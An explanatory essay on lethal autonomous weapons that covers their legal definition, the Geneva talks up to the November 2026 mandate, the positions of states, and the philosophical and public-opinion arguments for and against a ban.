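# Prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons: legitimacy, purpose and human control

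## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention in those steps. Governments have been discussing these weapons, officially called lethal autonomous weapons systems, at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but have not yet agreed on a binding rule. Campaigners and newspapers call them killer robots, though a drone, a missile or a fixed gun can qualify, because the definition depends on how the weapon carries out an attack.

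### One attack, step by step

In an invented example, an army unit wants to stop armoured vehicles from using a road behind the enemy's lines. A soldier loads a small explosive drone with a target profile, the set of sensor readings (shape, heat, radar signal, in some weapons a face) that the weapon will treat as a target. He sets the search area and a time limit, then launches the drone. It flies to the road and circles while its software compares the camera and heat sensor readings with the profile, passing over whatever does not fit. Forty minutes later something fits well enough, and the drone dives and explodes without anyone looking at the image and approving the strike. The sequence is the one in Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a briefing by one of the groups campaigning for a treaty.

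The soldier knew what kind of target the drone would look for, but not which vehicle it would hit, or when or where on the road, so he could not know who would be standing next to it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the same gap in the user's knowledge, which causes most of the legal difficulty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, contrasts these weapons with a bullet, whose path the shooter can foresee.

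A remotely piloted drone may carry the same camera and explosive as an autonomous weapon, but it is not one, because its pilot, however far away, watches the video, picks the target and decides to fire. Software that recommends targets sifts surveillance data and gives an officer a list, and the officer decides what to attack. Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that draws on The Guardian. As long as a person approves each strike, even in a few seconds, such software falls outside the definition, and a ban confined to autonomous weapons would not cover it. A weapon can also be autonomous without AI. An old example is a ship's gun that fires by itself at fast incoming missiles.

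It is hard to establish how widely autonomous weapons are already used. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in some conflicts. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) described the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with people still controlling them remotely, and cited a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. That figure covers drones in general and does not show how many chose their own targets. Even for a single attack, public information is often not enough to determine whether the drone did so.

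### Three duties, and who owes them

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, binds all sides in an armed conflict whatever their cause. It already applies to autonomous weapons, and Russia and the United States accept this as readily as Austria does. Three of its duties govern attacks:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at military targets, never at civilians or civilian objects.
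- **Proportionality.** Even against a lawful target, they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive beside the military advantage.
- **Precautions.** They must take feasible care to avoid civilian harm, for instance by checking the target, choosing a better moment, or calling the attack off when the situation turns out to be different.

In the example of the road, the soldier has to do most of this before the launch. He can respect distinction only as far as the target profile separates armoured vehicles from tractors and buses. To judge proportionality, he must estimate the harm to bystanders across the whole search area and time limit, since he does not know where or when the drone will strike. To call off the attack, someone must be watching and have a working link to the drone. None of this makes the weapon unlawful in itself. A judgement made at launch may hold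 for hours over open sea but be out of date within a minute in a town.

Only people and states have these duties, so a commander who sends a drone can break the law, as can the government the commander serves, but the drone cannot. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told Alabama Public Radio that the commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force and that nobody can hold a machine accountable for a violation. A ban therefore has to be addressed to somebody, whether the ministry that buys the weapon, the engineers who build it, the officer who plans the attack or the soldier who launches it.

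### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the "weapons convention" from here on), a 1980 treaty meant to prohibit or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The rules themselves are in protocols that states attach to the convention, including protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Most of those who want a treaty on autonomous weapons want it to be another such protocol.

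The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, and they decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others accept. Supporters of a ban blame this rule for a decade of delay, with good reason. But the rule also helps to keep the main military powers in the talks, which several smaller states value. Singapore's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that binding rules would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons did not join, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

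### From the first mandate to the votes in New York

In 2013 the parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in each of the next three years. In 2016 the parties set up a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (the "expert group"), which any party may attend. It produced eleven guiding principles in 2019 but no rules.

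The parties hold a review conference every five years, and at the one in December 2021 a majority wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were chiefly responsible for preventing this. Two years later, all the parties agreed that the expert group would draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in United Nations (2025). Delegates could set out what an agreement might contain but not decide whether it would be a treaty.

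Frustrated supporters had meanwhile gone to the UN General Assembly in New York, where no state has a veto but resolutions are not binding. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It passed a second on 2 December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Perrin (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, notes that this resolution raised the possibility of a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the use of the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) recounts that the resolution did not open treaty negotiations because a small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. It instead arranged informal consultations, which officials from 96 countries attended in New York in May 2025.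 In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a further resolution. The ICRC described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument.

Advocates like to cite these totals, but a vote for the 2024 resolution was a vote for more talks, and a state could cast it while opposing any ban. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots keeps a narrower count of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. That count was just over 70 in August, including 66 parties to the weapons convention (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). By early September it had reached 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority. In November, the press reported that around 100 countries favoured binding rules. Support for a treaty is broad and has grown, but it is still well short of the 166 votes for the resolution.

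### The text of September 2026

The expert group held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who circulated a draft and revised it as delegations commented. The group adopted its final report by consensus, formally on Friday 4 September 2026, though it was already Saturday by then. In den Bosch had suggested stopping the clock on Friday evening, and the session ended in the early hours. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

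Its first achievement is a shared description of an autonomous weapon, which the group had failed to agree on for years. The draft of December 2025, in CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2025), already described a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It added that a weapon can still fit this description when a person has set the target's parameters. The September version defines a system by what it "is capable of" doing, after the group declined to define it by purpose. In den Bosch also recorded how delegates were to read an exception for a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the phrase means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as one particular formation. The exception does not cover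 a category within which the weapon chooses its own targets. "Armoured vehicles on this road" is such a category, so the drone in the example above counts as an autonomous weapon.

The rest of the text, as In den Bosch presented it a week later, affirms that the law of war applies and sets out related prohibitions and regulations. It requires control and human judgement so that attacks comply with the law, and lists some measures for achieving this. It also has measures to reduce risks, including bias, at different stages of a weapon's life, and a part on responsibility and accountability. According to the ICRC, the report affirms that accountability for decisions to use these weapons cannot pass to a machine. The text has no legal force of its own, and Turkey put on record that the word "must" in it only restates duties that states already have.

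Much fell out in the last two days. On 3 September In den Bosch removed a whole paragraph which, according to Austria, had dealt with manufacturing among other things. His explanation, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows how hard the drafting was: some delegations would not accept "shall", because it is the language of treaties, and a softer "should" risked weakening obligations that already exist. So he dropped the paragraph and left its subject to future negotiations. Switzerland and Brazil both warned that day against any further dilution. More went all the same, and delegates and observers afterwards listed the losses:

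- every reference to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability (the last meaning that investigators can reconstruct afterwards why a weapon fired);
- a prohibition on weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate or limit, which Brazil regards as existing law;
- the requirement that a person authorise any material change to the mission or the targets;
- fresh legal reviews of a weapon after modification;
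- the references to ethics and to design and development.

The scope also narrowed. Human Rights Watch (2026) had welcomed draft wording on "applicable international law" because it included human rights law, which governs police and border forces as well as armies. According to the organisation, the final version covers only the law of war.

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the cuts to the text. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian report, says their delegations spent about 15 hours amending it. Austria, more diplomatically, spoke in the meeting of "a few delegations" and last-minute changes. The American delegate said some of the gaps, including the review of modified weapons, were there because the group had needed more time. That may be true of technical matters, but it is a weaker explanation for the omission of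 predictability and reliability, which Brazil said had been in every earlier version.

Delegations even disagreed about whether the report kept the two-tier approach. France and Spain said it did, while Cuba listed the approach among the things lost. The ICRC's assessment is probably the most accurate. The ICRC credits the group with a structure of prohibitions and restrictions, but finds that the report restates general rules of the law of war where it should have given guidance to those who build and use the weapons. The report does include a first tier of prohibitions, but this adds little to what the law already forbade.

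### Who wants what

The ICRC wants a binding protocol with two bans, one on unpredictable autonomous weapons and one on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used to attack people directly rather than objects such as missiles or tanks. ICRC (2026) would restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are military however they are being used. This would exclude a house or bridge that becomes a target only because of its use at the time. The argument for the first ban is legal, because a commander who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot carry out the three duties. Better engineering might answer that objection. Hinds described the second ban as a moral limit that no improvement in technology could remove, because an algorithm would still determine who lives and who dies.

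Stop Killer Robots similarly wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Such control requires people to have enough knowledge of each attack, and enough influence over it, to make the decision and answer for it. Before the November conference, the coalition joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in asking for a protocol negotiated within one year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) gives their reasons, including unlawful killings, biased algorithms and the fear that armies will come to depend on these weapons before any rule exists. The UN human rights office adds that weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals.

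Austria and Brazil lead the governments on this side, and with Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama they proposed opening negotiations in November. Austria mainly argues against those who consider existing law sufficient. Its delegate said, in effect, that everyone agrees the law applies, but without common rules each state will interpret it in its own way, and the law will weaken as interpretations multiply. Brazil wants a binding protocol and complained in detail about the September cuts, but both governments accepted the weakened text as a basis for negotiation.

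Russia takes the opposite view. Its delegate said in September that the law of war applies fully and that he saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions. He also claimed that the weapons can reduce the harm war does. Russia accepts that human control is important but would leave its forms and methods to each state, so each state would judge its own compliance.

The United States' position is harder to classify. It opposes binding rules. In 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct, and in 2026 it proposed five more years of work on non-binding guidelines. But its delegation praised the new definition and the paragraphs on human judgement as real advances. It also asked for longer, more technical meetings on how each existing rule applies to these weapons, and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. Supporters of a treaty will see these proposals as delay, but a government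 would also make them if it believed that the law was sound and only its application was unclear. The September meeting did leave several questions about application open.

Turkey set out its reservations more fully than anyone else. It holds that the expert group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that references to control and human judgement neither create a new legal standard nor require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It is not a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which contains the main written rules on attacks, and does not want the text to introduce those rules indirectly. Turkey also asked for protection for its arms research and industry. India made a similar plea against stigmatising new technology. Israel, which reporters count among the opponents of binding rules, told the September meeting little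 except that it prefers to continue under the weapons convention and that the agreed elements must prejudge nothing.

In 2021 China appeared on the list of 40 countries calling for new law, with the qualification "on use only". A ban on use alone would leave states free to develop, build and stockpile the weapons. In September 2026 the Chinese delegate asked only for a mandate acceptable to all, and in November reporters listed China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

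### The decision of November 2026

The parties' positions were largely unchanged when their Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure later forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. According to The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3, diplomats accused the Russian delegation of bad faith and said the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, according to the same account. This needs qualifying for at least France, whose delegate had said in September that the next mandate could be one for negotiations.

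The last dispute was over whether the mandate should include the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported the conference president, Julien Thoeni of Switzerland, as saying that some delegations would not accept it. At about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass was half full or half empty. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

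The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one. The expert group previously had to collect elements of an instrument, but now it must develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. The group must still work by consensus. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that some observers and former military officials already want states to prepare a separate process outside the convention, in case one of the 128 parties objects in 2028.

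## Judging the claim that machines must not decide to kill

The ICRC wants to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons however accurate they become, because an algorithm would still determine who lives and who dies. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) quotes the ICRC's distinction between objections based on the technology's limits and ethical objections that hold whatever the technology can do. Philosophers call an objection deontological if it counts against an act even when the act would have the best outcome. According to Skerker, Purves and Jenkins in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a deontological objection would have to count against using autonomous weapons even if they could achieve a just cause with the fewest possible deaths among civilians, enemy soldiers and one's own troops.

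Supporters of a ban have a practical reason to look for an objection that does not depend on the weapons making mistakes. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions successfully used the principle of distinction, and many have tried the same approach with autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that this argument makes the weapons acceptable once they can tell civilians from soldiers. They would put human dignity first. We can therefore test the case for a ban by assuming a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do and considering how much of the case against it remains.

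### Dignity and respect

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that nobody who cares about morality, dignity, justice and law can accept an automated system taking the decision to end a human life. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, developed the point further. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, summarises his case. The weapon treats its target as an object to destroy, and the target has no enemy in front of him to whose humanity he could appeal. The people in whose name it kills also lose something, because they no longer make the moral decision themselves. Human Rights Watch adds that a machine cannot understand what a life is worth. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

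1. Killing a person is compatible with his dignity only if somebody recognises him as a person and judges that he may be killed.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, the machine cannot do this and nobody else does.
3. Therefore killing by autonomous weapon violates the target's dignity, however accurate the weapon is.

The first premise already raises a problem. An artillery crew shelling a map reference twenty kilometres away does not recognise anyone, and neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. A soldier who lays a mine cannot know whom it will kill, because that depends on who later steps on it. If the premise is true, all of them violate the dignity of the people they kill. A supporter can accept that for anti-personnel mines, which most states have renounced, though mainly because of what mines do to civilians, but few would accept it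 for artillery.

One could weaken the premise and require only that someone judge that whoever is in a given place at a given time may be killed. Artillery fire on an observed trench meets this requirement, and so does an autonomous weapon that searches the same trench for thirty seconds while it is under observation. A drone that circles over a road for forty minutes before it strikes does not, because the soldier who launched it made no judgement about the moment of the attack. This weaker objection is worth keeping, but it does not condemn every autonomous weapon, because it depends on how much a person knew at the launch and how quickly that knowledge went out of date.

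The second premise is doubtful too, since the person who launches the weapon decides something. The philosopher Robert Sparrow tried to show that this person's decision is not enough. Skerker and colleagues recount that he started from Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre", in which Nagel argues that even in war we must treat our enemies as persons, so killing has to remain something one person does to another. Sparrow thought that a machine choosing the target breaks this relation, but he also saw a difficulty. A machine that is only a tool can no more come between the officer and the victim than a missile can, while one that is a moral agent can stand in the required relation itself. Skerker and colleagues add that Nagel was mostly concerned with how an attack treats its victim. An attacker respects a soldier by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as fighting, and not for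 his ethnicity or for being in the wrong district. A machine that could distinguish targets well enough could meet that standard.

Writers also mean different things by "dignity". Sharkey found the word used for a worth that nobody can lose, a social rank, a set of basic rights and the conditions of a decent life. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, the main critic of the dignity argument, confines it to the basic rights of individuals. He concludes that civilians living in dread of these weapons have the best claim that their dignity is violated, but people living under remotely piloted drones may feel the same dread. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* sets a more general challenge, which is to name a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with human dignity. Supporters of a ban have not agreed on one.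 Sharkey supports a ban and thinks the weapons offend against dignity, but that other weapons do too. She would rather argue from what machines cannot do.

The dignity argument is stronger outside war. Heyns's harshest words, quoted in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), were about unmanned systems that use force in law enforcement. A police officer may normally shoot only someone who is an immediate danger to life, so he has to assess that individual. A soldier may attack enemy soldiers because of their status, so he has less need to judge each one individually. The expert group's text of September 2026 covers only the law of war, so it leaves out law enforcement, where the dignity argument is most convincing.

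Sparrow has another version that avoids most of these problems. He argues that what counts as respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, yet nearly everyone regards it as a wrong done to him, because of what the act expresses. If most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt for his life, then it does express contempt, and we have a reason to forbid it. Skerker and colleagues object that the weapons people usually call evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel to their victims, while an autonomous weapon need not be any crueller than a soldier with the same missile. Sparrow can answer that, as with the corpse, an act can be wrong without causing suffering. But his argument then depends on how the public feels about these weapons, which may change.

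### Moral judgement and the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, set out to find an objection that better engineering could not remove. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they thought that existing objections tended to rely on the shortcomings of current machines. They proposed two of their own. One concerns rules:

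1. Deciding well whom to kill takes moral judgement, and no set of rules can capture moral judgement.
2. A machine can only follow rules.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise the judgement that the decision needs.

The law of war offers good examples for the first premise. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under ICRC guidance, they do so when an act is likely to cause enough harm, would cause it directly, and is meant to help one side at the expense of the other. Asaro observed that somebody has to interpret each condition in the situation at hand. Sharkey mentions insurgents burying their dead and children forced to carry rifles, whom a person might recognise as such.

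The second premise fits programs for which programmers write every rule in advance, but machine learning has weakened it. A machine-learning system acquires its behaviour from examples and may reproduce distinctions that nobody could write down, just as software recognises faces without anyone having defined a face. It may still draw these distinctions too unreliably for war, but that is a claim about error rates, and the objection was meant to hold regardless of them.

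Skerker and colleagues weaken the claim further by distinguishing three kinds of error a soldier can make. He can get the facts wrong, for instance by mistaking a camera for a gun. He can understand the situation but respond badly, by firing too late or missing. Or he can know all the facts but misjudge their moral weight. A machine incapable of moral judgement might make so few errors of the first two kinds that it still wrongfully kills fewer people than soldiers do.

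Asaro sensibly replies that if a machine is better at recognising civilians, the soldier should get its findings and then decide. Sharkey says much the same of sensors that would help commanders make sense of a confused battle. This seems to me right in substance wherever the soldier has time and a working link, because he can have most of the machine's accuracy and still make the decision himself. It helps less against an incoming missile, or when the enemy has jammed the link to a drone, and unfortunately those are the cases in which armies most want autonomy.

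The other objection of Purves and colleagues concerns motives:

1. It is wrong, other things being equal, to leave killing to something that cannot act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness, which machines lack.
3. Therefore it is wrong, other things being equal, to leave killing to machines.

They support the first premise with two imagined soldiers. One hates an ethnic group and joins a just war for the chance to kill its members, but he attacks only lawful targets and breaks no rules. The other, who is more like the machine, is a sociopath who follows every order correctly and feels nothing about the people he kills. Most of us would be uneasy about an army that recruited such men on purpose, even if its record was spotless.

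Purves and Jenkins, two of the three who raised this objection, later conceded with Skerker that it "cuts both ways". A machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either, so it will never kill out of hatred or revenge. If many soldiers have bad motives, a concern with motives might even favour the machine.

The person who deploys the weapon does have reasons. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) points out that these machines inherit their goals from us. MacIntosh (2017) argues that deploying a robot is ethically not much different from sending a soldier into battle, because in both cases a commander relies on an agent he does not directly control. The comparison is imperfect, since a soldier has his own reasons and can refuse. But an artillery shell has no reasons, and nobody thinks that is a defect in the shell.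 Purves and colleagues have to say that the autonomous weapon, unlike the shell, makes a choice that needs a reason behind it. They then face Sparrow's difficulty again, because they must credit the machine with enough agency to choose but too little to have reasons.

Purves and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of their position. A landmine improved to explode only under enemy soldiers would choose whom to kill, and would do so without the right reasons, so it would be open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine. They answer that sparing civilians can outweigh this objection. Similarly, they say that using autonomous weapons in general could be justified if the weapons did morally much better than soldiers. The objection is therefore too weak to support an absolute ban by itself.

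On the other side, Strawser had earlier defended a duty not to expose one's own soldiers to needless lethal risk. According to the Blog of the APA, he used this duty to justify remotely piloted drones in a just war. It gives less support to autonomous weapons, because a drone's remote pilot is already out of danger. It favours them only where remote control would fail and the alternative is to send people.

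A person killed in battle loses the same life whether a human or a machine selected him, and beforehand he would presumably prefer the enemy weapon least likely to kill him. Stephen Kershnar argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons pose no moral problem at all, and Susanne Burri is among those who have questioned whether it matters morally that a machine does the killing. Skerker and colleagues allow that using a more discriminating weapon may in one sense show its targets more respect, since they can be more confident of being spared if they surrender or are wounded. Sparrow replies, about civilians, that preferring one threat to another is not consenting to either. This is true, but it rebuts only the claim that the victims consented, not the claim that fewer of them would die.

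### Who may kill a soldier

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins offer their own argument, which they think explains what the others were trying to say. It begins with the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same right to attack each other, whichever side's cause is just.

1. Attacking an enemy soldier within the rules does not wrong him, because in taking on his role he gave up his claim against such attacks, and his enemies did the same.
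2. A person can give up a claim of this kind only to someone capable of bearing duties, which requires an understanding of what a life is worth.
3. A machine has no such understanding, and an officer cannot pass his own permission on to it.
4. Therefore an officer who leaves the targeting to a machine wrongs the soldiers it kills, even if all of them were lawful targets.

The third premise rests on everyday comparisons. A client who lets her accountant read her financial papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm. An executive cannot hand a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. By the same reasoning, an army of children or trained dogs would wrong the soldiers it fought.

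This is the best of the principled arguments, because it explains why artillery is different. The gunner chooses the target, so the permission to kill stays with someone entitled to it. The argument also holds however few mistakes the machine makes and whatever motives soldiers usually have. But it covers fewer weapons than its conclusion suggests. An opponent can say that a machine is either a tool, in which case the officer does the killing, or so sophisticated that it can bear duties after all. Skerker and colleagues reply that a machine could follow the rules of war better than people do without understanding them, but they concede that unsophisticated weapons are tools. A drone that matches heat and shape against a stored profile is probably a tool in their sense. A ban based on this argument would therefore allow the cruder weapons and forbid the more sophisticated ones, which is the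 reverse of what people worried about civilians would want.

The foundation is also disputed, because many philosophers deny that soldiers fighting an unjust war have any right to kill. Skerker and colleagues do not try to convince them. They model soldiers as volunteers and set aside the harder case of conscripts. They say they aim to explain why so many people recoil from killing by machine, and one of the three admits in a footnote that he does not find being killed by a robot worse than being killed by a terrorist.

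### Mercy

A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy who is asleep, or washing, or running away without surrendering. Sometimes he lets him go. The argument from mercy is that a machine never would:

1. Soldiers are permitted to kill enemies but seldom obliged to, and one who sees his target as a fellow human being may spare him.
2. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits its target profile.
3. It is wrong to remove the possibility of being spared.
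4. Therefore it is wrong to leave the attack to the weapon.

The third premise is difficult to defend as a matter of rights, because by definition nobody can demand mercy. Accepting a surrender and sparing the wounded are different because the law requires both, and a weapon that fails to do so makes an ordinary mistake. Bomber crews and gunners also don't see anyone to pity. Another possible argument is that war without mercy would be bloodier. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that compassion helps limit civilian deaths. But a machine without compassion also has no anger, fear or desire for revenge. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies between armies.

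Sharkey also reports the philosopher Patrick Lin's suggestion that, because a robot does not need to protect its own life, its makers could design it to wound where a frightened soldier would shoot to kill. They no doubt could, but an explosive drone that destroys itself on its target is not designed that way.

The argument from mercy still has some force, though it is limited. At close range, a soldier who sees the enemy's face may spare him, and replacing the soldier with a machine removes that chance, which has existed in every earlier war. Cantrell (2019) concludes in *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the loss of mercy and the loss of dignity together justify regulation built on existing law, but not a ban. That conclusion seems about right for mercy alone.

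### Tanks, missiles and people

None of these arguments applies to a weapon that shoots down unmanned rockets, because a rocket has no dignity, has given up no claim and cannot be shown mercy. Israel's Iron Dome is such a weapon, and its operators have only a fraction of a second to overrule it. A ban on all autonomous weapons therefore needs other grounds, such as their effects on international stability.

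Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, give duties and rights priority and consider consequences only where no duty or right applies. On this basis, they would prohibit autonomy in lethal weapons and allow it in some defensive weapons that attack only objects. They would also restrict autonomous weapons that threaten peace, even if those weapons harm no one directly.

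Their "lethal" covers more than the ICRC's "anti-personnel", which matters when drafting a ban. The British Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches a set area for armoured vehicles and attacks what it finds. Its targets are vehicles, but there are people inside them. If the objection is to killing a person without a human decision about that person, it applies to a tank crew as much as to an infantryman. The South Korean Super aEgis II, a fixed gun that can identify and fire on intruders by itself, differs from Brimstone in what its sensors look for, but both can kill a person without such a decision.

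Nagel's idea of respect supplies a better reason for treating anti-personnel weapons differently. A tank is a military object, and its crew chose, or at least accepted, a place inside it, so a sensor that recognises the tank recognises what makes the crew a lawful target. A human shape or a patch of body heat does not show whether someone is fighting, has surrendered or is a farmer. An anti-personnel weapon that relies on such a profile selects people to kill only because they have human bodies. This is the strongest principled objection in the debate, but it depends on technology more than its supporters would like, because much of it would not apply to a weapon that could recognise hostile conduct, such as firing a rifle.

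### The Martens clause

Supporters of a ban can make a legal argument that does not depend on winning the philosophical one. In 1899 the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed a clause for the preamble to the Hague Convention on land warfare, and states have repeated versions of it ever since. These include Article 1(2) of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions and a passage in the preamble to the weapons convention, which binds states such as Turkey and the United States that have not joined the protocol. Under the clause, people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom and, in the words that Sharkey quotes, "the principles of humanity and [...] the dictates of public conscience".

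The clause rebuts the argument that whatever no treaty forbids is allowed. It can also help lawyers interpret an unclear rule and give governments a respectable reason to negotiate a new one. Lawyers disagree about whether it goes further. On a narrow reading, it only confirms that customary law still applies. On a broad reading, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law, so a weapon could be unlawful because it shocks people. The International Court of Justice touched on this question in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not derive from it a complete prohibition of nuclear weapons, although they have shocked many people.

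It would therefore be unwise to rely on the clause to show that autonomous weapons are already illegal. It works better as an argument for making them illegal, but even that argument requires some evidence of what the public conscience is, and there is no agreed method for finding out. Votes in the General Assembly record the positions of governments. Opinion polls come closer to measuring the public's views, but a quick answer to a pollster may be a poor guide to conscience.

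### What the surveys found

The figures campaigners have cited most come from the polling company Ipsos. It found that 56% of respondents in 23 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons in January 2017, and 61% in 26 countries in December 2018. Two-thirds of the opponents in 2018 gave the moral reason that no machine should be allowed to kill, and more than half objected that the weapons would be unaccountable. These polls are now old, and Ipsos asked about the weapons in general, without describing an enemy who already had them or giving a comparison with how often soldiers make mistakes.

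*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a newer study with preregistered hypotheses, gives a more complicated picture. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

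The autonomous defence system ranked last in all nine countries, which supports campaigners' claims about where the public draws a line. But its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. Elsewhere, people were on average neutral or slightly in favour of accepting it. This does not prove that opinion has softened since 2018, because the countries and the questions were different. The researchers also acknowledge that a "defence system" sounds more acceptable than a weapon sent to find and attack targets. "Enemy units" could mean soldiers or vehicles, so the study cannot show whether people object more to anti-personnel weapons than to others.

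Jungherr and colleagues also measured principled opposition directly. They asked people whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether using them is morally unacceptable. They estimated how strongly this and other attitudes were associated with support for military AI. The coefficients below are standardised, so readers can compare them within each column. A negative coefficient means that people who held the attitude more strongly gave lower ratings.

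| Attitude | All six uses together | Autonomous lethal system only |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| AI is a risk to society | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Principled opposition was almost unrelated to views of military AI as a whole. It was associated with lower ratings for the autonomous lethal system, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and a general belief that AI does good predicted those ratings more than four times as strongly. Across the six uses, support was also 0.17 points higher on the seven-point scale for each additional point of hawkishness about the use of force.

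The middle row surprised the researchers, who had expected people worried about AI to oppose its military use. One of their explanations is that people who think AI is dangerous expect rival states to use it, and so want their own army to have it too. The survey cannot confirm this, and it did not cover Russia, Israel, India or Ukraine, where the question is most immediate. About 95% of the variation in support was between people in the same country, so there is little sign here of distinct national consciences or of a single conscience shared within each nation.

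### A principle or a belief about error

Researchers can test what changes people's opinions by giving randomly chosen groups different information and comparing their answers. A survey that asks for an opinion once cannot show this. Michael Horowitz ran such an experiment with American respondents in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Support for developing autonomous weapons rose significantly when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. He concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons offend the public conscience.

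In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka used an experiment with a large American sample to examine three concerns behind opposition to autonomous weapons: that the weapons are prone to accidents, that nobody would answer for the harm, and that death by machine is undignified. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed autonomous weapons to be more error-prone than weapons under human control. They found limited evidence that concern for dignity drove opposition.

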